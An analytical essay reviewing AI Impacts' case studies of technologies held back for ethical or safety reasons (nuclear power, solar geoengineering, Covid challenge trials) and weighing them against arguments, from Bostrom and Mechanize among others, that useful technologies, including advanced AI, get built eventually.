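# Technologies held back for ethical or safety reasons: nuclear power, geoengineering, Covid challenge trials and the lessons for AI

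## What counts as a resisted technology, and which ones AI Impacts lists

Some technologies go unused, or come into use years late, even though engineers know how to build them and somebody could gain a great deal. Often this is because money runs out or nobody takes an interest. In other cases people hold back because the technology might hurt somebody else, such as the neighbours of a power station or the volunteers in a medical trial. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely effects of human-level artificial intelligence (AI), calls such a case a "resisted technological temptation". In March 2023 it published investigations of three: nuclear power, solar geoengineering and human challenge trials for Covid vaccines.

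Katja Grace, who trained in philosophy and economics, co-founded AI Impacts. The group writes for AI researchers, philanthropists who fund their work, and policy-makers. Grace also runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, a large poll of AI researchers that has had four rounds, the first in 2016 (Grace, 2025). Two physicists, Jeffrey Heninger and Rick Korzekwa, did most of the group's work on resisted technologies. Heninger wrote the case studies, and Korzekwa, the group's director, drew lessons from them in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project* (2023).

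The interest in resisted technologies came out of an argument about AI. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) complained that few of the people who feared AI might kill everyone had seriously considered deliberately slowing it down. She blamed this partly on technological determinism, the view that technologies arrive largely regardless of what people choose, which makes trying to leave a profitable technology unbuilt seem futile and rather extreme. She replied with a list of technologies that she guessed were valuable and that safety or ethical worries had drastically slowed, including nuclear energy, fracking and geoengineering. She added that a page on the AI Impacts wiki, which is now the project's catalogue, might list more.

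In its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, AI Impacts asks when large, concrete incentives to pursue a technology can lose out to forces motivated by "uninternalized downsides". These are harms or wrongs that do not fall on the person making the decision. AI Impacts gives three examples: ethical concerns, risks to other people who have no recourse, and risks the decision-maker does not believe in. The third belongs on the list because a developer who thinks a danger is imaginary will leave it out of the decision, even if it could harm the developer too. If anything stops that developer, it will be other people's concern about the danger. AI Impacts wants to use the answer to predict how attitudes to dangerous AI systems might change the course of AI development.

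### Four tests

AI Impacts includes a case in its collection if some actor "might have expected to capture substantial value" from a technology but held back from pursuing it out of concern about harms that would not directly affect that actor. This definition implies four tests: feasibility, gain, restraint and reason. AI Impacts does not number them, and it takes feasibility for granted.

A technology can be resisted only if it is feasible, meaning that people could build it now or with a realistic amount of effort. Nuclear reactors are clearly feasible. So are human challenge trials, which deliberately infect consenting volunteers, for instance to test a vaccine; researchers have run dozens of them. Solar geoengineering, which here means spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere to cool the Earth (stratospheric aerosol injection), is harder to classify. AI Impacts' case study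 on the subject, *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year, which many governments could pay. But researchers had twice tried since 2010 to run an outdoor experiment, and neither experiment had taken place, so the case for feasibility is based on calculation.

Whether a technology passes the test of gain depends on value capture, the share of its total benefit that goes to whoever builds or deploys it. That share can be small. On AI Impacts' estimate, geoengineering might bring the world $1–10 trillion a year by the middle of the century, while one large country acting alone would gain on the order of $10 billion a year. AI Impacts' *Vaccine Challenge Trials* (2023) puts the value to society of a faster Covid vaccine in the trillions of dollars, but the extra profit for Pfizer or Moderna from a two-month head start would probably have been in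 the billions. Korzekwa considers uncertainty about who could capture the value the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. He cannot say whether the temptation was closer to $10 billion or to $1 trillion.

Restraint is a decision not to develop or deploy a feasible technology, whether permanently or temporarily. The formal definition seems strict, since it requires that the actor "did not" pursue the technology. Korzekwa's description is looser and includes actors who only "showed hesitation or caution". The choice between them substantially affects how many technologies count, because a delay of a few months is enough under the looser wording.

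The actor who holds a technology back also need not be the one who stood to gain from it. Drug companies had a clear interest in faster vaccine trials, but the resistance came from ethics review boards, the committees that must approve research on people and can stop a trial. These boards earn nothing if a vaccine arrives early.

The last criterion is that the reason for holding back must be a harm to others. The wording on AI Impacts' catalogue page, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, is slightly broader than on the project page. It requires that the downside not fall "imminently" on the decision-maker, so a harm that would reach the decision-maker only in the distant future could also qualify. Enforcement makes the criterion harder to apply. Korzekwa imagines that if Pfizer had infected volunteers in defiance of regulators and medical ethics, it would have lost its standing among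 doctors and might have ceased to exist. A company that obeys the rules for fear of such a fate is acting out of self-interest, but the case still fits the project's question because the people who made the rules had the volunteers in mind. The criterion is therefore best read as being about where the obstacle came from, whatever the developer's own motives.

Even on that reading, the evidence may not show whether a technology counts as resisted. American safety rules for reactors grew much stricter in the 1960s and 1970s, and building costs rose with them. AI Impacts says in its study of nuclear power, *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), that it does not know why the rules tightened. Opponents may have used regulation on purpose to slow nuclear power down. Or the regulator may have had no incentive to see plants built, in which case concern for other people explains less of the outcome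 than the catalogue entry implies.

### Two cases that fail

Grace's deliberately silly example of a technology that nobody pursues is a machine that sprays excrement into the user's eyes. Engineers could build one with existing technology, but probably nobody ever has, because nobody would gain from it. Its absence is therefore not evidence of restraint.

Grace uses the machine to make a serious point about AI. If some kinds of AI would do enormous net harm to their own makers, those kinds are at least as useless to the makers as the machine is, and no deep economic force pushes anyone to build them. People might still build them by mistake. On this view, nobody who understood the most dangerous AI would be tempted to build it, so avoiding it would take accurate information more than self-denial. The project's cases are relevant to the other possibility, that dangerous AI looks profitable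 to the people deciding whether to build it.

Penicillin comes closer to qualifying. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of a mould on bacteria in 1928, but by Grace's account nobody made a serious, well-resourced attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939. The drug proved feasible, and its potential value to patients was vast, since bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930, roughly 250 in every 100,000 people. Grace does not estimate what a developer could have earned. Penicillin falls short as an example because she mentions no one who held back for fear of harming others. She uses the episode to make a separate point, that small obstacles can stall even a very valuable technology and that economic forces are weaker than people suppose.

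Her evidence for the gap is thin. She credits a private conversation with Korzekwa, who "may have read" one published article and an internal AI Impacts draft. The example illustrates the definition well enough, since the definition does not depend on the exact dates, but it would need better support before anyone used it to measure how weak economic incentives are.

Penicillin also shows why the test of reason is so important. A neglected technology and a resisted one look alike, because both could exist but do not. To tell them apart, a researcher has to find out what the people involved were thinking, or at least what stopped them.

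### How AI Impacts chooses and studies its cases

AI Impacts describes a three-step method. Researchers look for possible cases by brainstorming, asking other people and reading, then choose a promising one and answer the questions in a document called the "Resisted Technological Temptation Guide". A footnote marks the guide "Forthcoming", but AI Impacts seems never to have published it. The guide does not appear in the *Sitemap* for AI Impacts' wiki, in a copy from May 2026, or the *Sitemap* for its main website, in a copy from August 2026.

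Without the guide, a reader cannot check whether Heninger asked the same questions about each technology, which weakens comparisons between the cases. AI Impacts does state that it records how much value an actor gave up and what caused the resistance, and all three case studies cover both points. Otherwise, their structures differ. Heninger organises geoengineering by possible actor, from global organisations down to coastal cities and oil companies. He covers nuclear power country by country, and challenge trials largely as a history of medical ethics.

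Researchers who look for resisted technologies will find some, and one good case is enough to refute the claim that profitable technologies always get built. But such a collection cannot show how often people resist tempting technologies, because nobody has counted the ones they went ahead and built. In a later essay, AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Heninger concedes that most technologies are neither banned nor stifled by regulation. He thinks that technologies that sound frightening are often banned or heavily regulated, but he claims only that the bans "sometimes work".

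### The catalogue

The table below gives the three investigated cases as AI Impacts lists them, with powers of ten written out. "Value resisted" is the estimated gain, in money or lives, that people gave up by not using the technology. A "warning shot" is an accident or scandal that turns opinion against a technology but is not the worst outcome people fear.

| Technology | Key actors | Value resisted | Period | AI Impacts' explanation |
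|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar geoengineering | Global organisations, large countries | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | From 1974 (first proposal) or 2006 (end of a scientific taboo) to the present | Scientists and environmental groups oppose the experiments that would have to come first |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | From 1964 (cancellation of a plant at Bodega Bay, California), 1987 (Italian referendum) or 2011 (German decision to close plants) to the present | Political decisions matter; local opposition grows into a national movement; warning shots |
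| Vaccine challenge trials | Drug companies, ethics review boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives for Covid-19 | From 1974 (US law creating review boards) to the present | "Asymmetric justice" for review boards slows medical research |

AI Impacts uses the term "asymmetric justice" to mean that people blame a regulator for harm from what it approves, but not for harm caused by its refusals.

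Every range in the table spans a factor of ten, so the figures are only rough orders of magnitude. For scale, Korzekwa notes that the world spends around $2 trillion a year on defence. The rows also measure different things. The geoengineering figure is a forecast of yearly benefits some decades from now, the nuclear power figure is a current yearly loss, and the challenge trials figure is a total for one pandemic.

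The catalogue's range for nuclear power does not match AI Impacts' other research. The group estimates elsewhere that the United States alone forgoes tens of billions of dollars and thousands or tens of thousands of lives a year. The catalogue's range is closer to the estimate for Germany, which is billions of dollars and about a thousand lives a year.

A more serious problem is that the column mostly records benefits to society. Those figures are right for judging how much society lost through caution, but they overstate the incentive for any particular actor, which is what the project was meant to study. If the estimate of $10 billion a year for a large country is about right, the $1–10 trillion listed for geoengineering overstates that country's incentive by a factor of a hundred to a thousand.

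Below the table, AI Impacts lists eleven "plausible cases" that it has not investigated or shown to pass the four tests: chlorofluorocarbons (once common as refrigerants), nanotechnology, airships, the genetic engineering of humans, scientific studies that ethics review or European data-protection law made too burdensome, the development of recreational drugs, dietary restrictions, genetically modified organisms, nuclear explosions for construction work, fracking, and various weapons. For several of these, it says the restraint holds only in some countries.

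AI Impacts has a separate list headed "Other notable failures of selfish expected value maximization in pursuing technologies". Selfishly maximising expected value means choosing the option with the best average outcome for oneself, weighing each possible result by its probability. The list is for actors who seem to have passed up a gain for some reason other than harm to outsiders. It has three entries, which AI Impacts again has not investigated: the "AI winters", when funding and enthusiasm for AI collapsed; the delay in nuclear weapons research early in the Second World War; and "Excalibur", which AI Impacts does not explain and which is presumably the American X-ray laser project of the Cold War. Penicillin would also fit this list, but AI Impacts has not added it.

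The main list uses a loose definition of restraint. Its single row for nuclear power covers an outright rejection in Italy, a phase-out in Germany and, in the United States, rules that leave new plants legal but too expensive to build. France, by contrast, embraced nuclear power. The list also includes challenge trials, although AI Impacts writes that they are not a temptation "which has been fully resisted", only one that ethical concerns have slowed. Korzekwa counts at least 60 such trials worldwide between 1970 and 2018. In a later AI Impacts essay, Heninger nevertheless groups nuclear power, geoengineering and challenge trials as examples of a long-term pause.

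The number of cases depends on how strictly one reads the definition. Geoengineering is the only one of the three that qualifies if a resisted technology must be one that nobody has deployed, and its feasibility is the least certain. Nuclear power also qualifies if refusal by some countries is enough. Challenge trials qualify only if the definition includes technologies that were delayed.

The entries are also getting old. In the copy found, AI Impacts last edited the catalogue on 23 October 2023, and its *Recent Changes* page listed no new edits to that part of the wiki in June 2026. All three periods in the table run "to Present", which can mean no later than autumn 2023.

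## The view that societies often leave valuable technologies unused

AI Impacts has investigated only three technologies in depth, but it looked for them because of a much broader view. On this view, people choose which technologies to develop, often turn down valuable ones, and can do so without a treaty or a world government. Grace argued for it in 2022, mainly from economic incentives and social norms. In the same year Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who works on AI governance, supported it with a long list of historical cases. Korzekwa then used the three AI Impacts investigations to suggest how resistance to valuable technologies works.

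### Finite incentives

Grace suspects that people who worry about AI treat any force, however small, as if it were unlimited. In her account, they assume that nothing can hold back a profitable technology, that a regulation is worthless if it would miss some dangerous projects, and that a delay doesn't count unless it can last forever. She replies that forces vary in strength, so even a large incentive can be outweighed. She calls her diagnosis a weak guess and possibly an unfair one.

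As evidence, Grace lists technologies that she thinks have moved far more slowly than they could have because of worries about safety or ethics. By her account, the US Food and Drug Administration, which licenses medicines, banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing 500,000 people worldwide every year. The first researchers to splice together DNA from different organisms organised a moratorium on their own work, then adopted guidelines that prohibited certain experiments. She also lists human cloning, which hardly any country pursues, even without an explicit agreement between them. In her own work, data-protection and ethics rules accounted for perhaps more than half of her effort on a harmless survey.

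The list is good evidence that caution slows many fields. It is weaker evidence of how strong the temptation to pursue these technologies was, because Grace only guesses that they have substantial economic value. She allows that nuclear, biological and chemical weapons may be on the list because they "just aren't useful". Even for strep A, where the death toll shows how much patients stood to gain, she does not say how much a vaccine manufacturer could have earned.

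### Coordination without a world government

One objection is that restraint by one country or company achieves little if a rival goes ahead. Grace thinks people picture coordination too narrowly, as a global treaty that every party always has an incentive to break. Much large-scale coordination involves no agreement. Almost nobody eats sand, because almost everybody knows it would do them no good. Hardly anybody wears Victorian clothes in the street, even if they find them more beautiful than modern ones, because it would look odd. A norm about acceptable speech can spread even if few people accept the reasons for it, because anyone who fails to enforce it risks punishment too.

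Grace thinks limits on technology can spread in the same ways. Countries with similar interests may pass similar laws without consulting each other, and she has the impression that quite different cultures converged on similar caution about many technologies on her list. Nuclear power is an exception, since France embraced it and Italy banned it. Her everyday examples also involve things people have little to gain from, such as wearing a top hat, which gives no one an advantage over a rival.

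Grace uses a simple game to show that even rivals who compete need not race. Two players each own ten units of wealth and decide whether to build a weapon. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other owns. Each player then does better by building, whatever the other does, as in the usual picture of an arms race.

Now suppose that if one or both players build, there is a probability *p* that everything both own is destroyed. A player who builds alone can expect 9 − 20*p* units, compared with 0 if neither builds, so when the other player holds back, it is better to hold back too once *p* is above 45%. If the other player builds, a player who holds back loses ten units whether or not disaster strikes, while one who also builds gets −1 − 10*p* on average, so building is better until *p* reaches 90%. Grace works through the case of 50%, where each player does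 best by copying the other. Mutual restraint is then stable, provided that each player expects it of the other.

Grace says she made up these numbers. A more detailed model of hers gives a less intuitive result. In it, the players divide their effort between making AI safe and making it powerful, and unsafe AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom. With the values Grace chose, a player whose rival puts no effort into safety should still put all of its own effort there, because half the benefit of that work passes to the rival, who is going to win. She considers the models flawed, but better than the intuitions that lead people to race.

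Both models depend on what the players believe. In the simple game, a player who puts the chance of disaster at 5% will build, even if the true chance is 95%. A well-informed player holds back out of self-interest, whereas something other than self-interest had to stop the builders in AI Impacts' historical cases.

### Maas's survey of history

In *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the legal blog Verfassungsblog, Maas collected a much larger set of cases. He argued that people have delayed, abandoned or never built many technologies that observers at the time thought inevitable. English investors, for example, avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The Tokugawa shogunate, Japan's military government, banned firearms for 250 years. States undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned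 most of them. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it.

Maas gives six causes for the delays on his list:

- nobody noticed the opportunity;
- inventors and investors were unsure of the law, as with the sawmills;
- local taste favoured something else;
- a government forbade the technology, as with the firearms;
- officials fought among themselves;
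- earlier choices had already drawn money and attention elsewhere.

He treats deliberate abandonment separately. Some governments dropped a technology because they judged it unworkable, too expensive or redundant, while others did so amid political instability, infighting or diplomatic bargaining. In "a few cases", he writes, restraint seems to have come from genuine concern about risks, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure.

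Only those few cases come close to meeting AI Impacts' requirement that the reason for holding back be concern about harm to others. Some of them would still fail, since a state that holds back to protect its standing abroad is acting in its own interest. The survey provides plenty of evidence that feasible technologies do not get built automatically. If the sawmill story is right, for example, a misunderstanding of the law held back a useful machine for centuries. But the survey provides much less evidence that people deliberately give up a technology for the sake of others.

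In a later comment, Maas put the number of candidate cases at about 160 and said that many needed much more analysis. He had also rated how strong the restraint was in each case and how well it might transfer to advanced AI, but called those ratings subjective. Grace names his survey as one of her inspirations, so her list is not independent of it.

Maas nevertheless thinks such lists are more likely to be too short than too long. People remember the dangerous weapons that states built and the arms-control agreements that failed, but a weapon that nobody built gets an obscure footnote at best. Some decisions to abandon a technology left no public record. Other technologies are so absent today that nobody realizes they were ever an option. Where a record survives, historians may wrongly assume that people abandoned the technology because it could not work.

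This argument is plausible, but a survey can also err in the other direction. If it includes technologies at the design stage, it will count some that would have failed anyway. It may also count technologies that somebody kept developing in secret. Korzekwa's best example of a government doing what others consider unethical is the Soviet Union's secret research on biological weapons. Like AI Impacts' catalogue, the survey leaves out the technologies that people went on to build.

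### How resistance works

Korzekwa looked for causes shared by the three AI Impacts cases. He warns that his essay, which AI Impacts has since retitled *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, sounds somewhat more confident than he is.

Korzekwa gives most weight to social norms, especially where regulators can enforce rules. A regulation defines what a company may do, and the norm makes the consequences of breaking it far worse than the official penalty. A chief executive or politician who even suggested building nuclear plants without meeting safety standards would risk their reputation. An oil executive who paid to spray aerosols into the upper atmosphere to protect his business would, he writes, sound like a villain in a Bond film. Regulators themselves lean towards refusal because of what AI Impacts calls "asymmetric justice".

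RAND, an American research organisation, also found norms important when it studied the governance of nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. This only partly supports Korzekwa, because the internet and encryption still spread around the world. Norms can strongly affect how people use a technology without stopping anyone from building it.

Scientists are especially influential while a technology is new. Politicians and the public tend to defer to what they take to be the official scientific view, and a small research community may follow a few prestigious members. By Korzekwa's account, the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. This is good evidence that individuals can have great influence. It also suggests that a taboo among scientists is a fragile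 restraint, since one respected person may be able to end it.

Accidents and scandals can shape opinion for decades. Opponents of nuclear power still cite the Fukushima disaster of 2011, and opponents of challenge trials cite the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left men with syphilis untreated. Korzekwa thinks these events may have caused the opposition, or people who already object for other reasons may find them useful in argument, but he does not know how much each contributes. He also considers public reactions hard to steer. He thinks the Chernobyl disaster was a strong reason to improve reactor design, but much of the public took it as a reason to abolish nuclear power.

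A warning shot does not always stop a technology. Maas's later literature review, *Advanced AI Governance* (2023), lists the car and aviation industries alongside the Three Mile Island meltdown as cases where accidents provoked strong reactions from the public and policy-makers. Governments regulated cars and aircraft, and both industries kept growing.

Korzekwa's last mechanism takes effect after people block a technology. Manufacturers normally learn to make a product more cheaply as they make more of it. The cost tends to follow a power law, *C* = *aQ*^(−*b*), where *Q* is the total quantity produced so far and *a* and *b* are constants. Each doubling of *Q* then reduces the cost by the same fraction, 1 − 2^(−*b*), which is about 20% if *b* is 0.32.

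Nuclear power seems to have followed this pattern until around 1970. Regulation and public opposition then made each new plant more expensive. They also left builders with fewer plants and small design experiments to learn from, so costs stayed high and discouraged further orders. Geoengineering is in a similar loop. Opponents object that nobody has shown it to be safe, but researchers cannot gather much evidence about safety without the experiments opponents have prevented. Korzekwa is less sure that the rarity of challenge trials has made researchers worse at running them.

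These mechanisms fit the three cases. But to find out which of them make restraint more likely, AI Impacts would also have to study technologies that went ahead despite hostile norms, cautious scientists or frightening accidents.

### Restraint or poor technology?

If blocking a technology keeps it expensive and unproven, people may conclude decades later that it was never any good, and sometimes they are right. Maas claims that electric cars had an equal share of the American market in the 1900s and declined because buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. Gietelink Oldenziel, commenting on an online version of the essay, found the point about masculinity deeply implausible. He thought it more likely that batteries could not compete with the combustion engine until recently, and estimated that their average energy density rose about fivefold between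 1990 and 2020.

His figures begin some ninety years after the period in question, so they are indirect evidence about early cars, but they show how much room for improvement batteries still had. Another commenter replied that the social and technical causes were entangled. The commenter argued that buyers thought of electric cars as feminine partly because the cars made shorter journeys and did not need cranking by hand, and that greater demand might have funded better batteries. Gietelink Oldenziel asked for numbers to support this, but nobody in the exchange provided any.

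Historical research on later electric cars also finds a mixture of causes. Eisler (2017), in *Materials research, super batteries, and the technopolitics of electric automobility*, attributes repeated disappointments largely to a belief that a battery is essentially a material, when it is part of a complex system. That belief kept engineers from appreciating the physical limits of batteries in real use. Eisler also argues that the idea of a car with a "super battery" served several entrenched interests. These findings do not confirm Maas's claim about masculinity.

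Maas had anticipated the general objection in his essay. He accepts that governments dropped some technologies because they thought them unworkable, too costly or redundant, and that the exact reasons are often hard to determine. But he argues that politics, treaties and public pressure also stopped some projects, and that people tend to overlook those causes when they assume that a state would have rushed to develop a technology if it had seen any chance of success.

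This answer is enough to refute the strict claim that every feasible and valuable technology gets built. But the list still does not reliably show how often societies chose to hold back, because we cannot confidently count a case as such a decision if we cannot separate the motives behind it. Project Excalibur, an American plan for missile defence in space, is one example. Maas puts it among the systems that the United States gave up because of risks and treaty commitments, but AI Impacts lists an "Excalibur", probably the same project, among technologies that people passed up for reasons other than harm to outsiders.

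Maas's own work has the same problem with biological weapons. In 2022 he counted the slow or limited progress of several weapons programmes as cases of deliberate non-pursuit or abandonment. *Advanced AI Governance* says that the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes, and that of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, ran into practical problems. It suggests that they lacked the right organisation, as well as know-how that scientific papers do not convey. Those groups were trying to build the weapons, so their failures are poor evidence of restraint.

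Comparing countries is a better way to separate the causes. France and Italy had access to much the same reactor technology, so poor technology alone cannot explain why France embraced nuclear power and Italy banned it. There is no such comparison for Maas's drawing-board weapons or early electric cars.

### Recent versions of the view

In 2025 and 2026 several writers put the same view more forcefully, usually with artificial general intelligence (AGI) in mind (AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work). In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) calls the supposed inevitability of AGI and superintelligence "a choice masquerading as fate". He thinks limiting them would take international cooperation, but less than people might expect. The journalist Garrison Lovely wrote *Obsolete*, a book about the AI industry whose subtitle refers to a "Trillion-Dollar Race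 to Replace Us" and how to stop it. Jacobin reviewed the book in *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026).

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025), O'Sullivan criticises technology leaders who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. Their obvious interest in being believed is a reason to check their claim carefully, but it does not make the claim false.

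*Acting Upon Us* (Tudge and Schmitt, 2026) reports that scholars who study science and technology in society have "conclusively rejected" technological determinism, which it defines as the idea that technology alone shapes society. One can reject that idea and still believe that competition will eventually lead someone to build every profitable technology.

Maas has continued to defend the role of choice. In his literature review, he attributes delay and restraint to public opposition, historical accident and regulation, some of it indirect. He writes that protests probably helped to slow or stop technologies ranging from geoengineering experiments to nuclear power. In a later book, *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025), he maintains that the path of AI "is not preordained" and that its governance is a human choice. *The Closing Window* (2026), however, examines how governments could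 become unable to restrain AI even if they wanted to.

Rayón-Viña (2026), in *A Review of Matthijs M. Maas’ Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance*, credits Maas with avoiding determinism but says he gives less detail on why actors who profit from speed or secrecy would voluntarily accept limits. In Grace's games, only developers who believe they are in serious danger themselves have a motive to accept limits. Other developers would need outside pressure, and the historical cases are most useful as evidence of how strong that pressure can be.

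## The view that useful technologies are built sooner or later

Many people who accept that societies have delayed valuable technologies still expect every useful one to be built eventually. According to the start-up founder and investor Zimmerman (2026), the philosopher Jacques Ellul believed in the early 1960s that technology follows a fixed course that leaves people with less and less freedom. The writer Kevin Kelly later compared all technology to a single evolving organism. Both views are forms of technological determinism, but they are too broad to check against particular cases. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI company Mechanize have made narrower claims about which technologies people will build.

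### Bostrom's conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) conjectured that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will eventually gain "all important basic capabilities" that any technology permitted by physical laws and material constraints could provide. He calls this the Technological Completion Conjecture.

The conjecture is about capabilities, so it does not require anyone to build a particular machine. Bostrom writes that people could gain a capability they had neglected by an indirect route, or because general progress had made the direct route so easy that "even a tiny effort" would be enough. If every government refused to fund solar geoengineering for two centuries, aircraft and materials would probably still improve for other reasons, until a small group could afford to do it.

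Bostrom's conjecture has no deadline, so it allows very long delays. He accepts that funding decisions can speed up some capabilities and delay others. He also points out that people may obtain a capability and never use it. AI Impacts' three cases don't contradict the conjecture, because engineers can already build reactors, researchers can already run challenge trials, and geoengineering may only be delayed.

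Bostrom says the conjecture would be false if some capability were so difficult that no amount of research could reach it, or if people could develop an important technology but never did, even though research in general continued. No historical record can establish such permanent restraint, because somebody might still build the technology next century. Bostrom does not insist that the conjecture is strictly true, and he also gives a milder version in which people eventually obtain most of the important capabilities.

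Someone who accepts the conjecture can still have good reason to delay a technology. Bostrom writes that the consequences may depend on the order in which technologies arrive and on the laws and culture in place at the time. A society that expects to face a dangerous technology eventually would prefer to have the safeguards first.

### The argument from Mechanize

Mechanize is a start-up whose business is automating work. Three of its founders, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, make a much bolder claim than Bostrom's. They argue as follows:

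1. Inventions depend on earlier inventions. Nobody could make a telescope before somebody had learned to grind lenses. People discover this "tech tree" and have no say in its shape.
2. Once the prerequisites exist, somebody soon takes the next step. The authors estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model in 2022.
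3. Governments can hold back a technology that has good substitutes. They cannot prevent one that offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages.
4. AI offers such advantages, because a machine can in principle perform any task. A country that refuses to adopt it will quickly fall far behind.
5. AI that replaces workers will eventually outcompete AI that assists them. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with no human workers.
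6. Somebody will therefore automate virtually every job, and a company can only choose whether to speed this up or wait for others to do it.

Some proponents of this view compare humanity to a stream that barriers can delay but not keep from reaching the valley floor. They expect people to develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever anyone chooses now, whereas Bostrom leaves the order open.

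They also think full automation is desirable, and they end the essay by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Their conclusion suits their business, since a company does less harm by building something if others would soon have built it anyway. But they do have relevant expertise. Fortune reported that Besiroglu had co-founded Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, where Barnett and Erdil had worked as researchers. When Besiroglu announced Mechanize, the head of the campaign group PauseAI US called him a traitor.

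The last step does not follow from the others. Even if full automation will come eventually, a company can still affect when it comes and what arrives before it. Luke Drago makes this reply in *Technocalvinism* (2025), arguing that "differential" development, speeding up some technologies relative to others, is achievable.

### Simultaneous inventions

The main historical evidence for the second step is that different people often invent the same thing at about the same time. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Hans von Ohain reportedly ran a jet engine in Germany in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran one in Britain that April. Barnett and colleagues quote the sociologist Robert K. Merton,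 who considered independent multiple discoveries the dominant pattern in science and thought that discoveries made only once were the ones that needed explaining.

This is good evidence that few inventors are indispensable. If Alexander Graham Bell had given up, Elisha Gray would probably have invented the telephone. A laboratory that stops work while others continue may therefore achieve very little.

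But nobody was trying to stop people from smelting aluminium or making telephones. A law or a shared norm can discourage every potential inventor at once, and a list of simultaneous inventions cannot show how often that happens, because it includes only things that were invented. Grace's example of penicillin also suggests that people don't always act quickly even when nothing forbids them.

Mechanize also points to societies that developed apart. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, their civilisation and his had been separate for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, currency, street grids, the concept of zero and professional armies. But the Aztecs had no iron tools or ocean-going ships, while people in Europe and Asia had been working iron for well over two thousand years. The comparison suggests that societies with similar problems find some of the same solutions,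 but not that they find them at similar times.

The authors add a parallel from biology: vertebrates and cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses) separately evolved very similar eyes. But the biologist Jerry Coyne, in a review of Kelly's book that Zimmerman cites, objected that evolution depends on chance and circumstance, so it is a poor model for a process with a fixed course. Both observations are correct. Evolution has produced similar eyes more than once, but many animals have never had anything like them.

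### Competition

Rivalry is a better reason than simultaneous invention to expect restraint to fail, because it explains what happens when somebody tries to stop. In a shorter chapter, also called *The Future of Humanity* (2009), Bostrom observes that when a country adopted policies that stopped growth, development continued elsewhere until other countries were strong enough to invade it or force it to reform. Companies face a milder version of this pressure. Andy Grove, who led the chip maker Intel, said in 1998 that if established firms did not do what could be done, new ones would.

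The pressure a rival exerts depends on how much it gains from a technology and how fast. A country without modern weapons might lose a war, whereas one that gives up nuclear power while its neighbour keeps it may pay more for electricity but is unlikely to lose a war as a result.

Bostrom also describes an exception, a "singleton", a world order with a single independent decision-maker at the highest level. It would have no outside competitor, so it could hold back a technology without being overtaken. He sees a long trend towards larger political units, from tribes to nations and some limited global governance. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, uses a similar trend to argue against the Mechanize essay. He grants that humanity is not very coordinated today, but he thinks it is becoming more so, and that a civilisation that acted intentionally could choose how its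 technology develops. This is a fair objection to a claim about the whole future, but it is less helpful for the next few decades, when countries will presumably still be rivals.

### Small payoffs and good substitutes

The third step is meant to explain away the historical cases of restraint. Barnett and colleagues argue that opponents could hold back nuclear power because people could burn coal, oil or gas instead at nearly the same cost. They consider nuclear weapons the better test, since no conventional weapon is a close substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to limit their spread.

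Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, similarly argues in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that the international ban on chemical weapons is no precedent for a ban on advanced AI, because AI would be far more useful to an army.

Mechanize's claim about technologies with an "overwhelming advantage" could be refuted. A counterexample would be a technology that engineers knew how to build and that promised its builder a quick and enormous gain available no other way, but that people left unbuilt for generations. The claim would be true by definition if "overwhelming advantage" meant only an advantage that nobody had managed to resist, but Mechanize does not define the term that way.

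The authors do not say how quick or how large the gain must be, or how close a substitute has to come, so a defender of the view can reclassify almost any counterexample after the fact. For example, the authors concede that human cloning looks like an exception, then explain that it would take decades or even centuries to give anyone a meaningful competitive advantage. That explanation is reasonable, because a clone takes as long to grow up as anyone else, but they offer it only once they know that cloning has not happened.

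Nuclear weapons, the defenders' own test case, support the view less clearly than they suggest. Heninger, writing for AI Impacts, notes that about ten countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could have built them. By his count, only the United States and France developed them independently. A defender could reply that many of the other countries rely on an ally's weapons, but that stretches "substitute" to include an ally's protection. A defender could also say that the claim is about the world as a whole, so one builder is enough to confirm it. This second reply is stronger, but it makes the claim much less informative about what any particular government will do.

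The paper's other examples of failed control are the printing press, British industrial machinery and strong encryption. Catholic monarchies censored printers but could not stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain banned exports of machinery in the early nineteenth century, and smugglers took the designs abroad. American restrictions on encryption in the 1990s collapsed within five years. In all three cases the technology already existed and governments were trying to control its use or spread. Heninger thinks regulators can prevent an innovation much more easily than they can stop an existing technology from spreading, because once a technology exists, imitators have the designs and can see the benefits. If he is right, these failures are weak evidence about whether regulators can prevent technologies that nobody has built yet.

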